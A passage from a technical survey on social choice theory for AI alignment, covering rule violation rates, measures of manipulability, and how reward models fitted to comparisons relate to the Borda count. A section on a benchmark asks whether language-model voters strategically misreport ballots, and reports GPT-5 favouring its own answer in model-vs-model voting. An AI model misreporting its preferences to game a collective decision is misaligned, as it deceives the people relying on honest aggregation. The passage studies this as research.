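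Testing for strategyproofness also requires comparing preferences. The tester replaces one voter's ballot with a false one and checks whether the original ballot ranks the new winner above the original winner. Measures of manipulability build on this check.

### Thirteen properties of committee rules

Caiata and colleagues studied rules that elect a committee with a fixed number of winners, similar to a shortlist of three responses that a developer might want. In every profile, 50 voters ranked 5, 6 or 7 options, and committee sizes ranged from one to one fewer than the number of options. For each combination of option count and committee size, they drew 25,000 test profiles from each of 17 distributions and checked the results for 13 properties.

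Several of these properties adapt familiar ones to committees. The Condorcet property requires a committee to win if each of its members beats every outsider by a majority. Dummett's condition protects minorities. For example, with 50 voters and five seats, 20 voters are entitled to two seats, so if all 20 put the same two options in their top two places, both must win.

Borda elects the options with the most Borda points, and the single non-transferable vote elects those with the most first places. The single transferable vote works in rounds. An option whose first places exceed a quota wins a seat and passes its surplus votes on, and if no option exceeds the quota, the weakest drops out. With one seat, this amounts to instant runoff. The rates for seven options, averaged over all distributions and committee sizes, were:

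| Rule | Mean of 13 properties | Condorcet | Dummett | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Trained network | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| Borda | 0.021 | 0.125 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.048 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 0.099 | 0.619 | 0.062 | 0.227 |
| Random committee | 0.237 | 0.845 | 0.326 | 0.406 |
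| Worst attainable | 0.440 | 0.919 | 0.555 | 0.620 |

"Best attainable" and "worst attainable" are the committees that break the fewest and the most properties on each profile. The worst committees fail only 44 per cent of the checks because some properties rarely apply. For example, strong unanimity requires the voters' shared favourites to win if everyone puts the same options on top, and the worst committees break it on 7.6 per cent of profiles. The single non-transferable vote breaks it on 4.9 per cent, which is low but nearly two thirds of the worst committees' rate. This can happen when all ballots are identical, because one option gets every first place and a tie-break fills the remaining seats.

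The best committees still break some properties because the properties can contradict each other. Suppose ten voters fill five seats from ten options, A to J. Four voters put A and B in their top two places, and the other six rank F, G, H, I and J above everything else. Four voters out of ten deserve two of the five seats, so Dummett's condition requires A and B to win. The Condorcet property requires all five seats to go to F, G, H, I and J, so no committee can satisfy both. Local stability, another of the thirteen properties, rules out a committee if a group of voters large enough to deserve a seat all prefer the same outsider to every member. On some profiles no committee is locally stable, and the best attainable committees violate local stability 5.9 per cent of the time.

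Borda's mean violation rate is less than half that of the single transferable vote, but about 70 per cent of the single transferable vote's violations are of the Condorcet property alone. The single transferable vote also never breaks Dummett's condition, which Borda breaks on 4.4 per cent of profiles. A developer who wants a shortlist to include minority views could reasonably prefer the single transferable vote despite its worse mean. Because some of the thirteen properties imply others, the mean also counts related failures several times, which weights the properties in a way that nobody chose deliberately.

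### Rules trained to avoid violations

Caiata and colleagues trained the network in the table on examples of the best attainable committees. For each training profile, they renamed the options at random so that the network couldn't learn to favour a name. They then tried every possible committee (35 for three seats and seven options) and recorded the one that violated the fewest properties.

The network takes three tables derived from the ballots: which option in each pair a majority prefers, how many voters prefer it, and how many voters rank each option in each position. Five hidden layers of 256 units turn these into one number per option, and the options with the highest numbers fill the seats. Training adjusted the network to bring these numbers closer to the recorded committees.

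The network's mean rate of 0.017 closes a third of the gap between Borda's rate and the best attainable rate. The network also violates the Condorcet property less often than the best attainable committees, which violate it when doing so avoids more violations of other properties. But the comparison with Borda favours the network, because Caiata and colleagues tested each network on the same distribution they had trained it on. When they tested networks trained on a mixture of distributions against 22 real seven-option profiles from PrefLib, the mean rate was 0.102, more than three times Borda's 0.030 but well below the 0.303 of random committees.

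Caiata and colleagues trained a second set of networks on only six of the properties, which together imply the other seven. These networks did worse even on those six, with a failure rate of 0.069 against 0.028 for the networks trained on all thirteen. The researchers think the simpler properties give a network something to learn from on profiles where the six can't all hold.

A developer who wants a rule that people can inspect might do better to adjust Borda itself. Caiata and colleagues searched for the best number of points to give each place on the ballot. For one winner among seven options, they found 1, 0.69, 0.51, 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0. Borda's points on the same scale are 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. The new points lowered the mean rate from 0.010 to 0.008 on the mixture of distributions.

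Training a network to copy a good rule is less reliable. One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks reproduced plurality's result on 95.4 per cent of uniformly random profiles. Plurality always satisfies neutrality (treating all options alike), but the network failed it on 19.5 per cent of profiles. The test is demanding because the network has to give matching answers under 50 different renamings of the options. Adding renamed profiles to the training data did not reliably help.

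Hornischer and Terzopoulou had more success when they trained networks to satisfy the properties directly. The best network, which averages its answers over all renamings, satisfied five properties on an average of 87.6 per cent of the profiles where they applied. Borda averaged 86.5 per cent and Stable Voting 88.6 per cent.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes the failures of copied rules partly to sharp boundaries between results. Near a boundary, one changed ballot can flip the winner, so a slightly inaccurate copy can pick the wrong one. A reward model is also a trained approximation, so a developer has to test the model itself rather than rely on the properties of the rule it resembles.

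### Choosing the profiles

Theorists most often draw every ballot uniformly at random, a distribution they call impartial culture. The Mallows distribution starts from a central ranking $\sigma$ and gives each ranking $r$ a probability proportional to $\theta^{d(r,\sigma)}$, where $d$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. At $\theta = 0.5$, each reversed pair halves the probability, and at $\theta = 1$ all rankings are equally likely. Urn distributions make a ranking more likely each time a voter draws it. Euclidean distributions place voters and options at random points in space, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest.

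How the ballots are generated affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. Caiata and colleagues found that most rules had higher violation rates on strongly structured profiles, such as single-peaked ones, than on uniformly random ones. When random ballots give all options similar support, few properties rule out any outcome. Berker and colleagues found the opposite for monotonicity, which failed unusually often on uniformly random ballots. They suggest that such ballots produce more majority cycles, which make failures more likely.

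How often a rule fails on single-peaked profiles can depend on how the profiles are generated. The two standard methods are due to Vincent Conitzer and Toby Walsh. Many of the rules that Caiata and colleagues tested often violated local stability on Conitzer's profiles but did not violate it on Walsh's.

The ranking of rules can also change between simulated and real profiles. On the 22 real profiles, the single transferable vote had a mean rate of 0.027, slightly better than Borda's 0.030, although its rate on the simulated profiles was more than twice Borda's. With six committee sizes and 13 properties, the rates on real profiles correspond to 46 and 52 violations in 1,716 checks. The difference is too small to put the single transferable vote ahead, but these results don't support Borda's large lead in the simulations.

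Much less is known about the profiles that AI feedback produces. Annotators usually compare two responses at a time, so their records don't contain the full rankings that these distributions generate. The nearest evidence is a result about cycles in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), which assumes that people rank responses independently and at random. The proof divides the responses into separate small groups, each with some chance of a Condorcet cycle, so at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three voters ranking three options produce a cycle in 12 of 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 per cent. With 30 responses split into ten groups of three, the chance that at least one group has a cycle is about 44 per cent.

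Real annotators agree more than this, but cycles also occur in other kinds of AI data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats AI models as the options and six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, as the voters. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of the metrics, so 51 of 57 is not the share of profiles that are cyclic.

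A single AI judge can also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A over repeated comparisons, and suggests that several consistent orderings produce these cycles. If so, one judge's feedback would resemble the votes of a divided group, and a Mallows distribution with one central ranking would describe it badly.

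Until somebody collects full rankings from a good sample of annotators, a developer should test a rule on several distributions and report the range.

### Sampling error

A test can also miss failures because the sample is too small. If a rule's true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

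$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 25,000 draws without a failure, this gives an upper limit of about 0.00012, or one profile in 8,300. A developer who runs the rule a million times a day could still get 120 failures. By the same formula, the limit is 0.75 per cent after 400 draws without a failure and 13 per cent after 22. The limit may be higher for logged feedback, since 25,000 profiles from the same 50 annotators are not independent draws.

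Only a proof can reduce the bound to zero. The core, another property that Caiata and colleagues tested, requires that no group of voters be able to fill its fair share of the seats with options that give every member of the group more approved winners than the chosen committee does. The method of equal shares, a committee rule that gives each voter a budget to spend on seats, does not guarantee this, but they recorded no violations in their simulations with seven options.

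Small samples also make it hard to compare rules that do fail. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's test on uniformly random profiles, Borda elected the Condorcet winner 95.5 per cent of the time and instant runoff 94.8 per cent. Each figure comes from 400 profiles and has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the test doesn't show which rule elects the Condorcet winner more often. Larger samples would settle that for random ballots but wouldn't make the ballots more realistic.

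### What an average rate hides

The violation rate gives every violation the same weight. In the earlier example with 21 voters, C is the Condorcet winner, but Borda elects B and plurality elects A, so each rule has one violation. However, C beats B by a single vote and A by five. A tester could also record the size of the majority that each rule overrules.

Averages also hide where the failures occur. Suppose annotators disagree sharply on 5 per cent of prompts, and a rule breaks a property on a fifth of those contested prompts but never on the uncontested ones. Its average failure rate is 1 per cent, but its rate on the contested prompts, where the choice of rule matters most, is 20 per cent. Reporting separate rates for contested and uncontested prompts would reveal the problem.

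A violation rate, like the theorists' bounds on manipulation, depends on the assumption that profiles arise by chance. A rate of one in 10,000 offers little assurance if an annotator can work out which false ballot causes the failure and submit it every time.

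## Measuring how easily a rule can be manipulated

Almost every usable rule fails strategyproofness, so a developer can't choose between rules using a pass or fail mark. Researchers instead measure how often some voter could gain by misreporting, how much that voter would gain, how many voters would have to misreport together, and how hard it is to find a false ballot that works. These measures can rank the same rules in different orders.

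### How often a voter could gain

The oldest measure is the Nitzan–Kelly index, which Veselova (2012) traces to work by Nitzan in 1985 and Kelly in 1988. It is the share of profiles on which at least one voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot while everyone else votes honestly. With $n$ voters and $m$ options there are $(m!)^n$ profiles, so if $d_0$ of them are manipulable, the index is

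$$NK = \frac{d_0}{(m!)^n}.$$

Even seventeen voters ranking three options can produce about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ profiles, so researchers estimate the index from a sample. In *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures in Impartial Anonymous Culture*, Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2015) compared seven rules with three options. For each rule and number of voters, they drew a million profiles, tried every false ballot for every voter, and counted the profiles in which at least one false ballot helped the voter who cast it. They drew the profiles from a distribution that makes every tally of ballots equally likely, regardless of who cast which ballot. Seventeen ballots can produce 26,334 tallies.

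Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes the options with below-average Borda scores, was the hardest to manipulate. Its index never rose above 0.15 and fell to 0.012 with 100 voters. The easiest to manipulate was 2-approval, which gives a point to each of a voter's top two options. Its index reached about 0.45. Every rule's index fell as voters were added, because a single ballot matters less in a larger group.

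These figures assume that a voter judges a tied result by its worst option first. When Aleskerov and colleagues assumed that voters look at the best option first, instant runoff was the least manipulable rule in many of the smallest groups, and Nanson's rule did better only as the groups grew. The sampling method mattered even more. From about 30 voters upwards, plurality had a lower manipulability index when all tallies were equally likely than Nanson's rule had when all profiles were equally likely. A developer could therefore make a weak rule look better than a strong one by testing them on different distributions.

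The index also counts every manipulable profile once, regardless of how much an annotator gains by lying or how few false ballots would work. For example, the seventeen ballots from earlier (six A,B,C, five C,A,B, four B,C,A and two B,A,C) count as a manipulable profile under both instant runoff and Borda, even though one annotator can replace the winner under instant runoff but can only force a tie under Borda.

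### How much the voter gains

Measuring the gain separates those two cases. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, give each voter a numerical utility for every option and assume that an even lottery settles ties. They define the profitability of a false ballot as

$$\frac{\text{expected utility with the false ballot} - \text{expected utility with the honest one}}{\text{utility of the voter's best option} - \text{utility of the worst}}.$$

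The denominator puts all voters on the same scale, so a gain of 1 means moving from the voter's worst option to their best.

Suppose each of the seventeen annotators values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. Under instant runoff, any one of the four annotators who rank B,C,A can, acting alone, turn a win for A into a win for C and gain 0.5. Under Borda, either of the two annotators who rank B,A,C can turn a win for A into a tie between A and B and gain 0.25. Across all seventeen annotators, the average possible gain is 0.12 under instant runoff and 0.03 under Borda. Under minimax, no annotator can gain by acting alone.

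This measure requires utilities, which annotators' comparisons don't contain. It also leaves out the harm the lie does to everyone else. When C replaces A under instant runoff, nine annotators gain 0.5 each, but six lose 1 each and two lose 0.5 each, so the group's total utility falls by 2.5.

### How many voters it takes

A rule that resists every single liar may still give way to a small group. On the seventeen ballots, the size of the smallest successful group depends on whether a tie counts as success:

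| Rule | Average gain for one annotator | Smallest group that forces a tie it prefers | Smallest group that replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0.12 | not needed | 1 |
| Borda | 0.03 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimax | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Under minimax, the two annotators who rank B,A,C can force a tie by both reporting B,C,A. This lowers A's worst head-to-head share from 8 of 17 to 6 of 17, the same as B's. They cannot make B win outright, because they already rank B above A and so cannot raise B's share against A. Changing the winner outright requires all four annotators who rank B,C,A to misreport, because C only ties with A if one of them votes honestly.

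A count of voters doesn't measure how easily those voters could coordinate. Four people who never meet are unlikely to agree on a false ballot, but one person with four annotation accounts can submit all four alone. The count is also accurate only if everyone outside the group votes honestly. Suppose the two B,A,C annotators manipulate Borda by moving A to the bottom, and two of the six A,B,C annotators respond by moving B to the bottom. C then wins with 18 points to A's 17 and B's 16, although all four of these annotators like C least.

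Some researchers ask only whether any group of voters could manipulate the result. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* describes simulated elections based on Netflix users' film ratings and measures the share in which some group would benefit from voting strategically. This extends the Nitzan–Kelly index to groups but doesn't account for how large the group must be, so a rule that one voter can manipulate on a given profile gets the same score there as a rule that takes a third of the electorate to manipulate.

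### Manipulating with partial information

All these calculations assume the manipulator knows everyone else's ballots. Real annotators seldom do, so a useful false ballot may exist without anyone being able to identify it. Holliday and colleagues measured this difficulty by training over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

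Each network played one voter. It received that voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- which candidate in each pair a majority prefers
- the size of each of those majorities
- the order of the majorities by size
- who would win if everyone voted honestly

The network then chose one of the possible rankings (720 with six candidates). Training rewarded it for picking a ranking that would have been best given the actual ballots. The researchers tested each trained network on at least 4,096 new elections and compared its average profitability with that of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always submits the best ranking.

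Borda was highly manipulable even by networks with little information. Instant runoff resisted them well, although the ideal manipulator did better against it than against some of the other methods. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in every majority cycle and elects any candidate left undefeated. On the seventeen ballots, it ignores C's 9 to 8 win and elects A.

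Borda is probably easy to manipulate because one ballot can greatly change the margin between two candidates. With six candidates, an honest ballot gives a voter's favourite one point more than their second choice. If the second choice is the main rival, the voter can rank it last and extend that lead to five points. This works in many elections, and the voter only has to know who the rival is. Networks could learn to profit from manipulating Borda at smaller sizes than they needed for Stable Voting, which picks one of Split Cycle's winners when there are several. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) supports the explanation with a proof that, with three or more options, even voters who know only who would win can manipulate Borda.

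Manipulating instant runoff can require a combination of facts that no single kind of information in the study contains. On the seventeen ballots, an annotator who ranks B,C,A gains by moving C to the top. To see this, they need to know that C is one first-place vote behind B, so the switch will eliminate B instead of C, and that C would beat A in the final round. The first-place totals show the first fact and the majorities show the second, but each network saw only one of these. With more candidates there are more rounds, and the later counts depend on where eliminated candidates' ballots go, which neither kind of information shows. An ideal manipulator can instead run the whole count with each possible ballot.

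The protection is incomplete, because networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly still achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff. A likely reason is that a voter whose least favourite candidate is about to win has little to lose by promoting a stronger alternative. Under minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information made a loss or almost no profit.

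Minimax and Split Cycle both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and one voter can rarely unseat that winner by voting dishonestly. Suppose W beats every other candidate head-to-head, and a voter prefers X to W. The voter already ranks X above W, so a false ballot can't help X against W. The voter would have to move W below a third candidate, Y, whom they like even less than W. This can only work if W leads Y by one or two votes and X wins the resulting cycle or tie. Moving W below Y shifts the margin between them by two votes regardless of the number of candidates, whereas the damage one voter can do under Borda grows with that number.

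Electing Condorcet winners isn't enough to make a rule hard to manipulate. Black's method and minimax both elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, but the study found Black's method, which otherwise uses Borda, much more manipulable. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because pairs of candidates can tie when the number of voters is even, and Stable Voting turns fewer of those ties into shared wins.

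The profits also depended on how the voters were simulated. They were highest when every utility was random, lower when rankings clustered around a central one, and lowest when voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map. On the map, even the best networks could not profit against minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. In the other two settings, sufficiently large networks profited against all eight methods when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Adding the sizes of the majorities helped little except against Borda and Black's method, where a voter can use them to calculate every Borda total.

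The choice between instant runoff and minimax depends partly on who can see the ballots. If nobody can, the study found that a manipulator with most kinds of head-to-head information makes similar absolute profits against either rule. If a participant can see all the ballots, instant runoff loses its main protection, as the seventeen-ballot example illustrates. The study covers only one manipulator at a time, so it can't show whether minimax would also resist a group.

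### Language models as voters

Holliday and colleagues had to train a separate network for each setting, but a general language model can read a voting rule and a set of ballots and reason about them directly. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. The model receives a voting rule, its own assigned preferences and the ballots of four other voters, and submits a ballot. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could have submitted and records which ones improve the result for the model and which give it the best result.

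The same check on the seventeen ballots takes six steps for an annotator who ranks B,C,A. Under instant runoff, C wins if they submit C,A,B or C,B,A, and A wins if they submit any of the other four rankings. The two ballots that elect C are therefore profitable, and both are optimal because no ballot from this annotator can elect B.

The benchmark has 600 elections with three to five options under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins. Only half the elections are manipulable, so a tester can measure both how often a model finds a profitable misreport and how often it misreports when it has nothing to gain. The tester also varies the prompt by asking for an honest ballot, asking for the best result, stressing the value of honest voting, or casting the model as an expert in voting theory.

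Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no results for language models, and they found none for this task in earlier peer-reviewed work. How often models find profitable misreports, how often they attempt useless ones and which rules resist them best therefore remain open. Their only measurements are for simple reference strategies. A voter who submits a random valid ballot finds a profitable misreport in 22 per cent of the manipulable elections:

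| Rule | Success of a random ballot in manipulable elections |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

These rates fit the idea that instant runoff resists manipulation mostly because manipulators lack the information they need. When an election is manipulable under instant runoff, nearly a third of the possible ballots succeed, more than twice the share under Borda. The table doesn't show how often manipulable elections occur under each rule, because the researchers fixed their number in advance.

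Random ballots also count as false attempts in 92.8 per cent of the elections where misreporting can't help, which is the chance that a random ballot differs from the honest one. The definition is strict, since a model that carelessly swaps its fourth and fifth choices under plurality is counted as making a false attempt even though the swap can't affect the result. To tell scheming from carelessness, a tester would have to separate such harmless changes from the rest.

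The planned tests limit each response to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and ask the model to output only its ballot. With five options there are at most 120 possible ballots, and a model that can write and run code could try them all. A low score under these limits would show that the model struggles to find misreports without running code, but not that a deployed agent with coding tools would struggle too.

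The closest evidence from real models comes from experiments in which models vote on each other's answers. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0 per cent of the time when votes were anonymous and 88.4 per cent when identities were visible. When agents could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8 per cent of the time, up from 54.1 per cent when they could not. Neither change proves strategic misreporting, because GPT-5 may have believed its answer was the best, and one agent's log shows that it took the majority's choice as evidence of which answer was right. The oracle benchmark avoids this ambiguity by assigning the model its preferences.

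### Computational hardness as a defence

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that a rule could be safe in practice if finding a profitable misreport took too much computation. They constructed a rule for which this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election. Later work proved the same for many rules. According to *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), the problem is hard even for a single voter under only a few rules, including the single transferable vote, which is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner.

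Some of these proofs need the number of options to grow without limit. Others, as *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) notes, allow a small number of options but give votes different weights. Friedgut and colleagues point out that a fixed number of options gives a voter acting alone a fixed number of possible ballots, so finding a manipulation cannot be computationally hard. A voter can rank three options in six ways and ten options in about 3.6 million. An ordinary computer can easily try all 3.6 million against a known set of ballots. With 20 options there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings, too many to try realistically.

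Even then, NP-hardness only guarantees that some elections are hard to manipulate. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, examined when finding a manipulation becomes difficult, and his results increased his doubts that complexity is a barrier at all. In his experiments, the single transferable vote was easy to manipulate. Holliday and colleagues' networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule to their benefit, although doing so is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. The networks didn't have to solve every election, because a manipulator benefits on average by succeeding in the easy ones and voting honestly in the rest.

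*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, however, cautions that many of the theoretical results about easy manipulation are limited in scope, and that correlations between real votes could make manipulation very different in practice. Groups also face a larger search than individuals. With five options, one voter has 120 possible ballots, but a group of four has $120^4$ combinations, or about 207 million. A computer can still search that many, and a group whose members share the same preferences can often start its search with the obvious lie.

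When an AI system chooses among a handful of responses, computational hardness offers almost no protection against a participant who can run code. Hiding the other ballots offers more protection, because extra computing power can't recover votes the manipulator has never seen. But the manipulator can still guess those votes, and a model voting alongside copies of itself may guess fairly well.

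## Learning one reward from many people's comparisons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the link mentioned earlier between Bradley–Terry rewards and the Borda count. It holds when annotators compare all pairs equally often and each response can take any score.

### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $a$ to response $c$. At the best fit, a small change to any one reward can't reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, so the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ is zero. This gives

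$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s average number of Borda points per ballot, and the left-hand side is the number the fitted rewards predict. The fit therefore reproduces every response's Borda total, though it may get individual contests wrong.

Now add ½ to both sides, as if $a$ had also met itself and drawn. The left-hand side becomes $S(r(a))$, where

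$$S(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma\big(t-r(c)\big)$$

runs over all the responses. $S$ is the same function for every response and it always increases with $t$, so a response with more Borda points must have a higher reward. Developers often add a penalty on large rewards, but this only adds another increasing term and leaves the order unchanged.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank A,B,C and 40 per cent rank B,C,A. A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of a majority. But A averages 1.2 Borda points, B averages 1.4 and C averages 0.4, so B gets the highest reward. If A's reward is 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24, which predicts these results:

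| Contest | Annotators | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

If A and B start out equally likely and the reward counts ten times as much as the drift penalty, reinforcement learning makes B about 21 times as likely as A. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same profile with five people choosing a colour. They find it counterintuitive that the trained model would favour red when three of the five like blue best.

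B leads because of C, which everyone ranks below B but only 60 per cent rank below A. The result therefore depends on how often C appears in the data. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a pool, the derivation still works, with each comparison weighted by how common the other response is in the pool. B then has a higher reward than A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Changing how responses are sampled can therefore reverse the order of A and B even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

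It is less clear whether B is the wrong answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes Borda as underweighting intense majority preferences in favour of options that many people accept as a second choice. Here 40 per cent of annotators rank A last, and none rank B last. Suppose the majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. But if the majority value B at 0.1 and the minority value A at 0.9, with the other values unchanged, the average is 0.46 for B and 0.96 for A. Both populations give identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many the developer collects.

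### Rewards computed from features

Borda satisfies Pareto optimality, but real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they have to score responses no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that this need to generalise makes some voting properties inapplicable and requires new definitions for others.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model that generalises. Each response $c$ has a list of features $x_c$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them,

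$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,x_c\rangle,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum but has their own weights. The developer sees only the rankings and looks for the single $\theta$ with the lowest loss.

Their counterexample starts with three responses with two features each: $a$ at (2, 1), $b$ at (1, 1) and $c$ at (0, 0). Two thirds of annotators have weights (1, 1) and rank them $a,b,c$, while the rest have weights (−1, 0) and rank them $c,b,a$. The best fit has weights of about (0.47, 0), so it ignores the second feature. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of $c$ at (−0.01, 0.02), along with near-copies of $a$ and $b$. Both groups score the copy of $c$ at 0.01 and $c$ itself at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. The fitted weights barely move when the copies are this close, and they give the copy a lower reward than $c$.

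Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains the failure with an even smaller case, with one annotator and a limit on the total size of the weights. Put $a$ at (1, 0), $b$ at (0, 0) and $c$ at (−0.01, 0.01), and let the annotator's weights be (0.5, 1). The annotator scores the responses at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so they prefer $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. If the fitted weights must have length 1, weights in the annotator's direction give a loss of 1.68. Weights of about (1, 0.004) reduce the loss to 1.32 because they widen $a$'s lead over both other responses. They also wrongly rank $b$ above $c$, but those two are so close together that the mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

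Disagreement among annotators keeps the weights small in Ge and colleagues' example, even without an explicit limit. When annotators split over a pair, a large reward gap in either direction fits some of their labels poorly. Because the weights stay small, they mainly fit comparisons that are common or that involve very different responses.

Human annotators rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more for methods like Constitutional AI, where each written principle can count as a voter. A few principles will often all agree, and a violation then means that a response can get a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic. In these counterexamples, though, the reversed responses have nearly identical features and the reward gap is tiny. Even when the reward counts fifty times as much as the drift penalty, a gap of 0.01 makes the worse response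 only about 1.6 times as likely as the better one. The danger is greatest if the features fail to separate a safe response from a harmful one.

### Richer rewards and better-spread data

A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem, because a larger set of responses can bring it back. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the annotators linear and let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree $d$ in the features. Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can both still fail, even with two features and three annotators. The proof uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 112 for degree 10.

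They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for fixed-architecture transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Changing the data works better. An annotator with linear preferences chooses between two responses based only on the direction of the difference between the responses' features. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences all have the same length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward fitted to such data satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two annotators' preferences point in different directions. The guarantee also covers comparisons that aren't in the data.

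The proof relies on symmetry. If the data is evenly spread and the length of the weights is fixed, turning the fitted weights towards an annotator's own weights always lowers that annotator's share of the loss. If the fitted weights went against a direction that every annotator favours, turning them towards that direction would bring them closer to every annotator's weights at once. The total loss would fall, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

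A developer can easily rescale all the differences to the same length, which matters because the result can fail if lengths vary with direction, even when the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data this takes, but it could be a lot when responses have thousands of features.

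Pairwise majority consistency still fails with evenly spread data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51 per cent of annotators have one set of weights and 49 per cent another, the property requires the reward to follow the 51 per cent completely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the other group instead. A developer may well prefer a reward with weights between the two sets.

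### Alternatives to the standard fit

#### Leximax Copeland

Developers who want to follow majorities could penalise the reward only when it disagrees with a majority. Ge and colleagues show that this gives pairwise majority consistency, but any linear rule that uses only which side has the majority violates Pareto optimality. Sometimes no set of weights matches all the majorities, so the rule has to overrule one. Because it treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a unanimous one, it may overrule the unanimous one.

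Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, starts from each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats head-to-head. The rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking. It then fills each remaining place in the same way. In the 60/40 example, A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, so the rule ranks them in that order if the features allow it.

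Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency (whenever some weights can produce the majority ranking). It also ranks a response first if a majority of people do, and it is monotonic, meaning that extra support for the top response never moves it out of first place. All four properties concern only the order of the responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the reward gaps, which the rule does not determine.

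Adding a copy of a response can still change the result. On the seventeen ballots from earlier, each response beats one other, so all three have a Copeland score of 1. If every annotator ranks a copy of C just below C, the scores of B and C rise to 2 and A can no longer win. In the same way, whichever response would have won the tie loses if we add a copy of the response that beats it.

The rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and a few comparisons per annotator can't show that reliably. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* offers a more practical algorithm for linear rewards that handles incomplete preferences and cycles. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm violated the two main properties less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit. Running it efficiently on many responses remains an open problem.

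#### Nash learning

Nash learning finds its policy by solving a game in which two players each choose a distribution over responses, and a player's payoff is how often annotators prefer their response to the other player's. Without a drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, so in the 60/40 example the policy always gives A, the Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* notes that a missing Condorcet winner implies a cycle. Nash learning therefore randomises only when the majorities contain a cycle or a tie.

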